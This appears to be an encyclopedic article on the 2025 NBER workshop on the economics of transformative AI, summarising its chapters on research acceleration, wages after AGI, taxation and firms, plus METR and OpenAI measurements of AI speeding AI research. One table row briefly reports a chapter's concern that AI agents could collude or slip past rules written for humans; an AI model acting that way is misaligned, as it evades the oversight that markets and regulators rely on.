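# The NBER Workshop on the Economics of Transformative AI

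## How the workshop came about and what it asked of its authors

The Economics of Transformative AI Workshop was a meeting of economists about what would happen to research, growth, wages, taxes and much else if machines matched or surpassed the best human minds. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) held it at Stanford University on 18 and 19 September 2025. The NBER is a private US nonprofit that runs conferences and issues working papers for academic economists. Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia organized the workshop. The meeting produced sixteen studies, which the University of Chicago Press published as a book in 2026, each with a comment from one or more other economists.

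"Transformative AI" means AI that brings a large, lasting rise in the rate of economic growth or progress. The term is about AI's effects, while the more familiar phrase, artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes what a machine can do. A machine could in principle do everything a person can and still barely raise growth, if it cost too much to run or if something else held the economy back. A good part of the workshop was about this gap between what AI can do and its effect on the economy.

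### The meeting and its assignment

NBER gave each paper 50 minutes: 20 for the authors, 10 for a discussant (an economist assigned to comment on the paper), and 20 for questions. Microsoft and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a philanthropy that supports academic research, paid for the meeting. Only invited people could attend, which NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop* (2025) notes is generally true of NBER conferences.

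The assignment was unusual. Brynjolfsson opened the meeting by asking the participants to suspend disbelief about the AI of the next few years. He described it as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek explain the phrase as millions of systems, each at least as capable as the brightest people in virtually every cognitive domain and working 10 to 100 times faster than any human. Authors were to assume that such a technology exists and work out what follows in their own field.

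The organizers grant that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, or whether it is possible at all. But they argue that it deserves careful analysis even before anyone knows how likely it is, because the probability is not zero and the consequences would be enormous. Brynjolfsson said at the meeting that if the technologists get anywhere close to what they are trying to build, the economy cannot stay the same.

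The papers' conclusions are therefore conditional on such AI arriving. Someone who thinks it is fifty years off can still accept a chapter's account of what would happen to wages if it came. The sixteen papers assume the technology, so they add no evidence that it is coming. The editors do not always separate this assumption from a prediction. Their introduction begins with the claim that "we stand at the threshold" of perhaps the greatest economic change since the Industrial Revolution. The claim relies on forecasts by AI laboratories and their leaders, who have an obvious interest in the matter.

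The assignment also left authors to make many of their own assumptions. Amodei's phrase covers cognitive work but does not mention robots, who owns the systems, or what they cost to run. Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb stayed close to the phrase and modeled a sudden supply of geniuses. Pascual Restrepo went further and assumed that machines can do every economically valuable kind of work, while Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre looked at American workers as they are now. Chapters that seem to disagree may therefore be assuming different AI systems.

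Many of the papers use the same few terms. In a task model, output comes from many distinct tasks, each done by people or machines, and automation means that machines take over tasks one after another. Compute is the rate at which an economy can perform computations, measured in floating-point operations per second. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers, around 60 percent in the United States.

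### Origins

NBER held its first conference on the economics of AI in September 2017, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb edited the volume that followed in 2019. AI then mostly meant systems that were good at one narrow job, but Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, looked further ahead. He told the 2017 audience that the brain is a computer made of meat and that "there is no magic there". He did not think people could do much that computers would never learn to do. Agrawal and colleagues recount that Agrawal read parts of that talk aloud at the start of the 2025 workshop. Kahneman was arguing about what is possible in principle, not predicting when it would happen.

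The direct forerunner was a Workshop on the Economics of Transformative AI, held in March 2024 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. It seems not to have been an NBER event. The main record of it is in the acknowledgments of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a November 2024 white paper by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal. They thank the Asilomar participants and credit the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, with funding and support.

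The white paper helps explain why the three were in a hurry. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was that a general AI system would arrive in 2062; by the time of writing, the forecast was 2032. Much of the draft is about how economists could tell that a transformation was under way. The three propose watching several indicators, including compute, energy use, productivity, interest rates and the labor share, and they doubt that any single one has a point at which AI becomes transformative. They do cite a threshold that others had suggested, which is real output growth of at least 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the industrial-era average.

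The white paper, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), became an NBER working paper in September 2025, the month of the workshop. It groups its questions under nine "Grand Challenges": growth, invention, the distribution of income, the concentration of power, geoeconomics, the quality of information, the safety of AI, meaning and well-being once machines do most of the work, and the dynamics of the transition. *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, published a version in 2026.

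The agenda counts AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs combined, so it rises when an economy gets more out of the same labor and capital. If the historical average is about 1 percent a year, which is roughly right for the United States, the threshold is 3 to 5 percent. At that rate, the same inputs would yield twice the output after 14 to 23 years, instead of about 70. This threshold is much lower than the 30 percent yardstick, at which total output doubles in under three years, so an economy could comfortably meet the agenda's definition without coming near 30 percent growth. Benjamin Jones's paper on research and development uses a different threshold, a tenfold acceleration in the rate of progress, according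 to Nielsen (2025) in *Transformative AI Changes the Future of Work and Firms*.

The last of the nine challenges is transition dynamics. A trained AI system can be copied quickly, but the things that make it useful change slowly, such as power plants, workers' skills, the law, and the way a hospital or a bank organizes its work. The agenda calls this a speed mismatch between AI and its complements. It asks how the mismatch would affect the rollout of AI and how societies could keep the costs of adjustment down, through policies such as retraining subsidies, grants for firms that reorganize, and regulatory "sandboxes" where companies can experiment under lighter rules. It also asks how to prepare for crises during the transition, such as sudden mass unemployment. This challenge fits awkwardly with the workshop's assignment. Authors who start from a world that already has transformative AI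 skip the period when the mismatch would cause problems, and they have to add that period back if they want to study it.

The book has no chapter devoted to geoeconomics, the use of economic strength against other states. The closest is the paper by Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, which deals partly with countries that import their AI.

At least one chapter, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), existed as a draft by 26 January 2025, nearly eight months before the authors met at Stanford. It is by Charles Jones of Stanford, not the Jones whose argument about research was just mentioned.

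### Beside NBER's other AI conferences

The workshop is easy to confuse with the series that began in 2017, which still runs. NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* announces the tenth annual conference for 23 and 24 September 2026 in Toronto, organized by Agrawal, Gans, Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker of MIT. Anyone, with or without an NBER affiliation, could submit a suitable paper by 4 June, and the organizers then chose among the completed papers. The special subject for 2026 was AI in China. Most of the suggested topics concern present-day AI, such as its adoption, its regulation and its effect on productivity.

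The organizers of the Stanford workshop first settled on a premise and then asked particular people to work out its implications, each for a particular area. As a result, the volume's chapters on public finance and on the meaning of work share a starting point, which would have been unlikely with an open call. But people who weren't invited couldn't submit papers disputing the premise, so disagreement had to come from the discussants, who did challenge it in places.

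The two meetings involved many of the same people. Agrawal organized both. Gans and Goldfarb wrote a chapter for the workshop. Goldfarb and Tucker each commented on a chapter, and they lead the NBER initiative on digital economics and AI under which the workshop took place. The Sloan Foundation supports both.

### The volume

Several papers went online around the time of the meeting, well ahead of the book. Korinek spoke of "some urgency to get things out" in a *New York Times* article of November 2025 that DT Next reprinted. The book, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, came out in 2026. Its five parts cover the foundations of the subject, markets and organizations, labor and human welfare, information and knowledge, and policy.

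NBER's rules forbid policy recommendations, so the policy part contains none. An author may say which policy follows from a stated objective, but not that a government should adopt it. In practice the difference is small. Korinek and Lee Lockwood derive a formula for the best tax on AI systems, and Charles Jones calculates how much a society should be willing to spend on AI safety.

Half of the chapters concern research, growth, wages, displaced workers, competition, taxes and safety spending. The table covers the other half. Its descriptions of the findings come from Agrawal and colleagues and from Nielsen, and its discussants' names come from the contents list of *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

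| Authors and subject | Main finding | Discussant |
|---|---|---|
| Coyle and Poquiz: measurement | GDP statistics miss free AI services and many gains in quality, so official figures may hide much of AI's effect | Carol Corrado |
| Hadfield and Koh: an economy of AI agents | Agents could collude, or slip past rules written with human psychology in mind; contract law and market oversight would need a redesign | Kevin Bryan |
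| Shahidi, Rusak, Manning, Fradkin and Horton: agents and markets | Agents that search, bargain and monitor at almost no cost make markets cheaper to use, but can also clog them | David Rothschild |
| Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs: firms | Once any startup can rent genius-level AI, advantage moves from talent to data, relationships and physical assets | Toby Stuart |
| Ludwig, Mullainathan, Pink and Rambachan: personal choice | Personalized algorithms could help people choose what they would want on reflection, against their own biases | Abhishek Nagaraj |
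| Brynjolfsson and Hitzig: central and local decisions | AI can collect and process local knowledge that central planners always lacked, which favors centralized decisions | Avi Goldfarb |
| Mullainathan and Rambachan: science | Algorithms can turn researchers' hunches into hypotheses that others can test | Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl |
| Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet: the information ecosystem | AI that passes information on without rewarding its producers weakens the reason to produce it | Wei Li |

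The chapters by Shahidi and colleagues and by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reach opposing conclusions about how AI will change firms. Shahidi and colleagues start from Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms exist because using a market is costly. Someone has to find a supplier, haggle, write a contract and check that the other side keeps it. If AI agents do all this at very little cost, a company has less reason to keep the work in-house, and firms should shrink. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig start from Friedrich Hayek's case for leaving decisions to people on the spot. That case assumed that what a shop assistant or regional manager knows could not be written down and sent to headquarters, and that headquarters could not have processed it anyway. AI eases both limits, so the person at the center can know what the person on the spot knows, and control tends to go to whoever has the knowledge. On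 this argument, organizations should centralize and perhaps grow.

Both mechanisms can operate at once. A firm's boundary depends on the cost of using the market relative to the cost of management, and AI lowers both. Which falls faster is an empirical question that neither argument settles. Nielsen adds that cheap expertise in marketing or finance may help small local businesses most, but notes that the evidence so far mostly points to concentration in retail, finance and utilities.

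The chapter by Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet extends an old puzzle that Stiglitz wrote about with Sanford Grossman. If market prices revealed everything that anyone knew, nobody would pay to find anything out, and then prices would have nothing to reveal. AI summaries could create a similar problem for journalism. A reader who gets the substance of an investigation from a chatbot does not visit the newspaper, so the newspaper loses income and does fewer investigations. AI also makes falsehoods cheaper to produce, and although it can help readers detect them, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet worry that production will outpace detection. In the extreme case, the model can produce what the editors call "informational collapse". How close that is depends on whether AI companies end up paying for what they use.

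*The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2: The Economics of Transformative AI*, a different book with nearly the same name, appeared in December 2025 with 21 essays and five editors, including all three workshop organizers (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Several workshop authors also wrote for it, among them Korinek and Lockwood, Betsey Stevenson, and Agrawal and Gans.

### What the organizers did next

Outside NBER, the organizers were free to make recommendations. On 13 July 2026, they and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, released a statement titled "We Must Act Now". In it they say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They demand that economists, policymakers and technology leaders build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI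 so that it complements people (quoted in Forbes, 2026).

More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) counts sixteen Nobel laureates among them, while a Reuters report, BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026), counts fifteen. Executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). One of the laureates is Daron Acemoglu of MIT, whose own estimates of AI's effect on productivity have been modest. The wording helps explain how such a group could agree, since a person can sign a statement that AI *may* become more powerful and *could* transform the economy without expecting either to happen.

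NBER does not appear to have announced a second workshop on transformative AI as of early December 2026. NBER's *AI and Economic Measurement* announced a conference at Stanford for 7 May 2026, with Brynjolfsson as co-organizer, on the subject of Coyle and Poquiz's chapter. Korinek co-directs an initiative on the economics of transformative AI at the University of Virginia, which runs scenario-planning workshops for scholars in every field.

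All three organizers have ties to companies. In the disclosures that NBER publishes, Agrawal lists paid talks and consulting, shares in technology companies, pay from a program at Toronto that helps startups, and seats on the boards of the business-services firm Genpact and the robotics company Sanctuary. Brynjolfsson reports that industry partly funds his laboratory and that he was paid for some of his more than 400 talks.

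Korinek's tie is the closest. By July 2026 he was on leave from the University of Virginia and working at Anthropic, where he heads research on transformative AI, according to Cole (2026) in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. Anthropic is Amodei's company, so one of the three people who based the workshop on his phrase now works for him. The interest in the essay predates any sign of the job, since the white paper cited Amodei in 2024, when Korinek signed as a member of the University of Virginia and of GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. The tie probably matters more for a single chapter than for the assignment, because Korinek also co-wrote the paper on how governments might tax AI companies' systems and computing power.

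## How far AI could speed up research

Income per person in the United States is about 18 to 20 times what it was in 1870. In *AI in Research & Development*, an online talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) attributes this growth mainly to people finding new and better ways of doing things. If AI sped up that search, its effect on research could matter more than anything it does in factories or offices. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, wrote the workshop's paper on how large the effect could be.

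### Tasks, machines and bottlenecks

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) applies a task model to research. To develop a cancer drug, for example, a laboratory has to choose a protein to attack, work out its shape, find a compound that disrupts it, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. In the model, people can do every task, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some of them. The laboratory has a fixed budget and gives each task to people or machines, whichever do more of it per dollar, so even a very capable machine goes unused if it costs too much.

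The rate of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and a parameter, θ (theta), that captures the strength of bottlenecks. When θ is lower, the worst-performed tasks hold back the whole project more.

θ amounts to a choice of average. Raise each task's output to the power θ, take the ordinary average, and raise the result to the power 1/θ. Suppose a project has two tasks, one performed at a level of 1 and the other at 100. With θ = 1 this gives the arithmetic average, 50.5. As θ approaches 0 it gives the geometric average, which is 10. With θ = −1 it gives the harmonic average, just under 2. If the 100 now rises to infinity, the arithmetic and geometric averages grow without limit, but the harmonic average never gets past 2. "Bottlenecks kill infinities," as Jones put it in the talk.

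Jones thinks θ is about −1 in a typical research field. His most direct evidence is a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Every estimate was below zero, and the median was about −1. But the study looked at differences between the people on a project, not between machines. Applying its results to AI requires assuming that a slow task holds back an excellent machine the way a weak colleague holds back a strong one.

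Jones also points to Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science that uses the same harmonic average. If the work that takes up half of a program's running time becomes instant, the whole program runs only twice as fast. His other argument comes from economics. The arithmetic for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand, and a computer does it in a minute. Economists run regressions all the time, yet their understanding of the economy has not improved nearly that much. This evidence is suggestive at best, since progress in economics is hard to measure, as Jones conceded in the talk.

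Other economists have modeled weaker bottlenecks. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) presents work with Ajay Agrawal and John McHale in which research productivity is the product of four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. Because the stages are multiplied together, making one of them ten times better makes research ten times more productive, and there is no limit to the gains from improving a single stage. Oettl warns that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the rest, but a good stage can make up for a bad one far more in this formula than in Jones's.

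### What the numbers come to

With θ = −1, tasks behave like steps a laboratory does one after another, so their times add up. If the laboratory divides its budget to finish as soon as possible, the tasks that use a third of the money also take a third of the time. Roughly a third of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes to things other than labor, so Jones mostly uses a third as the machines' share.

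Suppose machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, which take up a third of research time and a third of a laboratory's budget. Eliminating that time would make research 1.5 times as fast. Spending the freed money on people would speed up the remaining tasks by another factor of 1.5. Together, these gains would multiply the rate of progress by (2/3)^−2, or 2.25.

The same reasoning gives the other ceilings. Each is 1 divided by the square of the share of today's budget that goes to tasks AI has not perfected.

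| What AI becomes infinitely good at | Budget share of the remaining tasks | Ceiling on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All of today's machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| Those and 25 percent of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| Those and 50 percent of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 times |
| Those and 90 percent of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

AI speeds up research much less if it takes over more tasks without getting better at them. Suppose that machines now do half of all tasks on a third of the budget, and then take over the rest at the same average productivity. Even complete automation, which Pascual Restrepo's chapter assumes is possible for all work, then makes progress only 2.25 times as fast. If today's machines were barely worth using, extending them to every task would not speed up progress at all.

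Jones requires transformative AI to bring a tenfold rise, which is roughly the low end of the acceleration that came with the Industrial Revolution. The volume's editors suggested the same target. Automating 50 percent of human research tasks allows at most a ninefold rise, so AI has to take over slightly more than half of them before a tenfold rise is possible. If AI took over 60 percent, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now to reach that target. At 80 percent, they would have to become about 10 times as productive. Amodei's country of geniuses would therefore not be transformative in this sense if most human research tasks required physical work, laboratories or patients.

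The threshold depends heavily on θ. At θ = −1/2, which still means substantial bottlenecks, it is about 30 percent of human tasks under Jones's formula. It also depends on how large a rise the definition requires. The organizers' research agenda uses a three- to fivefold rise, although it applies that figure to the productivity of a whole economy. For a rise of that size at θ = −1, infinitely good machines would need to take over only about 13 to 33 percent of human tasks.

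These multiples all apply at the moment AI improves, and the long-run gain may well be smaller. Each advance can make the next one easier or harder to find. For anything measured by its growth rate, such as income per person, discoveries have to get bigger in proportion to the existing level just to keep growth steady. Jones cites evidence that discoveries don't grow this fast in the economy or in computer chips. If so, a leap in AI would give growth a boost that partly fades.

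A second bottleneck arises across the economy, where fields that advance slowly hold back total productivity, much as slow tasks hold back a single field. Jones noted in the talk that over the last five decades, the computing a dollar buys has risen by a factor of about 10^17, while total factor productivity has roughly tripled.

Much smaller gains would still raise living standards substantially. If AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times as high as today, instead of about 15 times. Jones calls this "economically meaningful AI". The growth rate would rise by less than half, which is possible in his model even if AI never takes over any human tasks.

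### Hall's comment on people and spending

The economist Bronwyn Hall (2025) wrote the comment on the paper. As Jones describes it, Hall looked at particle physics, where computers have enormously improved some of the central tasks. People still do a large share of the important work, partly because new tools can create new tasks for them.

This fits poorly with the model, which assumes a fixed list of research tasks, so every task a machine takes over leaves fewer for people. If a new detector or AI system also produces results that people have to check and interpret, the human share falls more slowly than you would expect from counting automated tasks. Reaching the threshold of about half could then take much longer.

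Hall also examined how to measure spending shares, which matters because the machines' share of spending sets the ceilings. Much of the third that does not go on labor pays for buildings and materials, which AI can't obviously replace. If half of that third, a sixth of the whole budget, goes on things AI can't improve, the ceiling would be about 18 times instead of 225, even with AI perfectly performing 90 percent of today's human tasks. A tenfold rise would then require AI to take over about 78 percent of human tasks, up from 53 percent. The case for transformative AI therefore depends a good deal on how much spending goes on things AI can't improve, which research statistics do not settle.

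### Genius on demand

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) ask who would do the work if geniuses suddenly became plentiful. They model questions as points on a line, with one known answer in the middle. The farther a question is from that answer, the less existing knowledge helps. Routine workers, such as paralegals who apply precedent, extrapolate from what is known. Beyond a certain distance, they do better not to answer. Geniuses work out each answer from scratch, and the effort this takes rises with the square of the distance.

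Suppose a perfect answer is worth 1 and routine workers reach their limit at a distance of 0.4. With a suitable figure for the effort, a routine worker's answer at distance 0.1 is worth 0.75 and a genius's is worth 0.99, so the genius adds only 0.24. At 0.4, the routine worker's answer is worth nothing and the genius's is worth 0.84. At 0.5, the farthest question, the genius's answer is worth 0.75. In this example, a manager with few geniuses would send them first to questions at 0.4, where they add the most.

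The manager then gets an unlimited supply of AI geniuses, which work the same way as human geniuses but perhaps less efficiently. In the short run, routine workers keep their questions. AI takes over the human geniuses' easier work and answers questions that nobody answered before, while the human geniuses move to the farthest questions, where they have the largest advantage over AI. In the long run, the manager reassigns all the work, and AI can take the routine questions too.

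In the volume's introduction, Agrawal and colleagues say the delay arises because organizations have mostly arranged their work so that it doesn't require solving unusual problems. If many geniuses suddenly became available, they would therefore have little to do until workflows changed, and their value would depend on the demand for solving hard problems.

The long-run displacement of routine workers follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. In the model, they keep some questions only if an AI genius would do worse than nothing on the hardest question they can handle, and an AI that weak would hardly count as a genius. The manager also considers only the value of the answers and doesn't pay for wages or computing. In a real firm, a high price for AI could keep routine workers employed.

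The two papers differ on bottlenecks. *Genius on Demand* treats the value of an organization's work as the sum of the values of its answers, which in Jones's terms means θ = 1 and no bottlenecks. That seems reasonable for a law firm with many unrelated clients, but it fits a drug company badly, because a brilliant answer about a protein is worth little until somebody has run the trials. The geniuses' new knowledge is also "ephemeral", meaning that it answers the question at hand but does not help with the next one. The paper is therefore more useful for understanding the division of labor than the speed of discovery.

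### Measurements from AI companies

By late 2026, researchers had measured how much AI speeds up AI research, which allows a partial test of Jones's model. The most thorough study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

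The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

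METR's figure measures the speed-up, which is the outcome in Jones's model, rather than any of the three quantities behind it. If AI is responsible for 80 percent of a doubling, progress has been about 1.8 times as fast. With θ = −1 and Jones's other starting figures, his formula gives 1.8 if AI takes over about three quarters of human tasks while machines get no better, or if it takes over only 5 percent and machines become ten times as productive. The first case leaves far fewer human bottlenecks to overcome.

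The starting figures may not suit an AI company, which probably spends much more than a third of its research budget on machines, mostly on computing. If the share were two thirds, infinitely good machines could increase progress ninefold without taking over any more human tasks. But much of that computing runs experiments, and a cleverer AI researcher still has to wait for them to finish.

METR also saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). This is weak evidence against a low θ, because in Jones's model, making machines slightly better speeds up progress by the same amount whatever θ is, given the machines' share of spending. Bottlenecks matter only once machines are far ahead.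 Outsiders also can't check much of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity, uses the amount of code researchers produce to look for bottlenecks. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the other half was a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could at most double their output of useful code. A larger increase would suggest weaker bottlenecks, unless much of the extra code was hardly worth writing. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

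OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, comes closer to measuring the share of tasks that machines perform. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Results varied by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

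Putting 46 percent into Jones's formula would be a mistake, because the figure leaves out longer work and any tasks researchers chose to keep for themselves. It is also an arithmetic average of successes and failures, the kind Jones warns about in benchmark scores. In research, a single mistake can ruin a project. The arithmetic average of 79 and 25 percent is 52 percent, while the harmonic average is 38 percent. The lower number is not a forecast either, since people can step in where agents fail. But someone has to find out which results are wrong, and checking is the kind of new human task that Hall's comment raises.

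A success rate also doesn't show how productive machines are, because for Jones that depends on cost. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in charges for coding agents. Whether that is cheap depends on what it would have cost to have people do the same work.

OpenAI itself expects the overall speed-up to lag behind such figures because AI research has many potential bottlenecks, as its earlier post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If those tasks prove hard to automate, they could limit how fast research moves.

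Neither METR nor OpenAI has measured θ. Jones suggests measuring it by breaking a research project into tasks, deliberately varying how well some of them are done, and seeing how much the final result changes. The experiment looks feasible because PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to replicate twenty machine-learning papers, already divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks.

AI research may also be unusually easy to speed up. Oettl points out that almost every stage of software development is digital, including testing, so an AI system can go through the whole cycle thousands of times without touching the physical world. A new drug needs clinical trials that take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion. Even a reliable doubling at Anthropic would therefore be weak evidence of how much sooner patients could expect new drugs.

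## What growth and wages would depend on after AGI

In his chapter, Pascual Restrepo examines what would make an economy grow and what workers would earn once machines can do every kind of work. An earlier paper by one of the workshop's organizers and a colleague, written outside the workshop, covers the transition to that point and makes the chapter easier to judge.

### The race between automation and capital

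In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, meaning the compute a machine would need for each. Adding a column of numbers takes very little compute, while walking over rough ground takes a lot, although people find it easy. At any moment, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially, much as computing power has.

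Because the tasks complement each other, plentiful machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable, so wages can rise while machines take over more tasks. The rise ends when too many people are left for too few tasks. Suppose the economy has ten units of capital (computers, robots, factories) for each unit of labor. Labor then stays scarce until machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or 91 percent. Beyond that point, people and machines do the same tasks, and a unit of labor earns only what a unit of capital earns. Wages start falling before that point, and the fall can be steep. In one example with strongly complementary tasks, wages climb until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks and then drop by about 85 percent.

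Long-run wages depend on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is, because a brain can only compute so much, machines reach it in finite time and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there is no limit, some tasks always remain for people, and wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation crowds people into fewer tasks, while new capital makes their labor scarce again. With the paper's parameters, wages keep growing as long as the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by less than 18 percent a year, and they grow fastest when it shrinks by 9 percent. Above 18 percent, wages collapse even though some tasks still require people.

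Korinek and Suh simulate four cases.

| Scenario | Wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise about as fast as output, roughly 2 percent a year |
| Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation, then a long tail of hard tasks | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

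In the collapse, wages fall to the return on capital and stay there. By the paper's formulas, that level is about 64 percent below the wage at the start of the simulations. Output growth settles at 18 percent a year.

The outlook for wages is worse if production also needs an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. If a tenth of all income goes to the owners of that input, wages peak after about 10 years even in the slowest scenario, and labor stops being scarce after 25 years.

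### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks at where the economy ends up and leaves out the ranking of tasks. Restrepo is a Yale economist who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. His model assumes that AGI arrives and that compute grows without limit. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every economically valuable kind of work with a finite amount of compute. That amount may be enormous, so AGI makes it possible, but not necessarily worthwhile, to replace every worker. The definition covers physical work, which computers do by controlling machines, and therapy, where Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch.

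He then sorts work by whether growth depends on it. Bottleneck work must expand or become ever more valuable if output is to grow without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, science and national security. Supplementary work can stay fixed while output grows, and its value stays limited. He suggests this includes crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

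The word "bottleneck" caused some confusion at Stanford. Benjamin Jones uses it to mean a badly performed task that holds back a project today, while Restrepo defines it in terms of growth without end. Andrey Fradkin, who wrote one of the other chapters, recalls that a key comment at the meeting was to rename the concept (Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*).

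Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck is also broader than the word suggests. It includes work that output can grow without, if one more hour of that work keeps getting more valuable. In the averages Jones uses, this is true of every task whenever θ is below 1. Supplementary work exists only if people can get so close to having enough of something that they stop bidding up its price.

### Wages tied to the price of compute

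Restrepo's main result is that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If only people did one kind, an extra hour of it would become more and more valuable, because the number of people is fixed while everything else expands with compute. The price of the compute needed to replace that hour is bounded, so the hour would eventually be worth more than the compute, and machines would take on the work.

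Despite appearances, this is consistent with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, under which even a country that is worse at everything gains by specializing in what it is least bad at. In the workshop slides, *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo asks why AI shouldn't make the bread and leave the wine to people. If it did, there would soon be far too much bread and hardly any wine. In Ricardo's theory, when one country is vastly larger than the other, it makes both goods and sets their relative price.

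An invented economy of ten workers illustrates the effect on wages. Its output is the square root of bread times wine. Matching one worker takes 1 unit of compute in baking and 4 in winemaking. Without machines, half the workers bake and half make wine, so output is 5 and everyone earns 0.5. After AGI, with plenty of compute, all ten make wine because a worker saves more compute there. Each worker is then worth 4 units of compute, and each unit yields a quarter of a unit of output, so each worker earns 1.

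| Compute | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | 35 | 1 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 260 | 1 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 2,510 | 1 | 0.4% |

After AGI, output equals a constant times the sum of compute and labor, with labor measured by the compute it saves. Before AGI, more machines made each worker more productive, because output depends on bread multiplied by wine. Now more machines only add to the total, and output grows as fast as compute. The wage stays at the cost of the compute that would replace the worker, and the labor share tends to zero.

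The cap also applies to wages in supplementary work, because firms would replace anyone who earned more than the cost of the compute needed to do their job. People keep this work because it pays too little to be worth automating, so their jobs may be stable, but their wages stop growing.

Restrepo writes that much of today's work "may never be automated", and calls this an intriguing possibility. In the popular article *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributes to him the stronger claim that most human work won't be automated. Restrepo's model does not give the share of work that is supplementary, which could be zero.

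### How far away a vanishing labor share is

Once machines can do everything, the labor share cannot exceed the human share of total compute, where each person counts as the compute needed to replace them. Restrepo bases that amount on estimates of the brain's computing power, most of which fall between 10^16 and 10^18 flops. At 10^18 flops each, 8 billion people come to 8 × 10^27. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at 10^21 flops, which makes the limit on the labor share more than 99.999 percent, effectively no limit. If computing capacity grew to 10^28 flops, the limit would fall to 44 percent, and at 10^30 it would be 0.8 percent.

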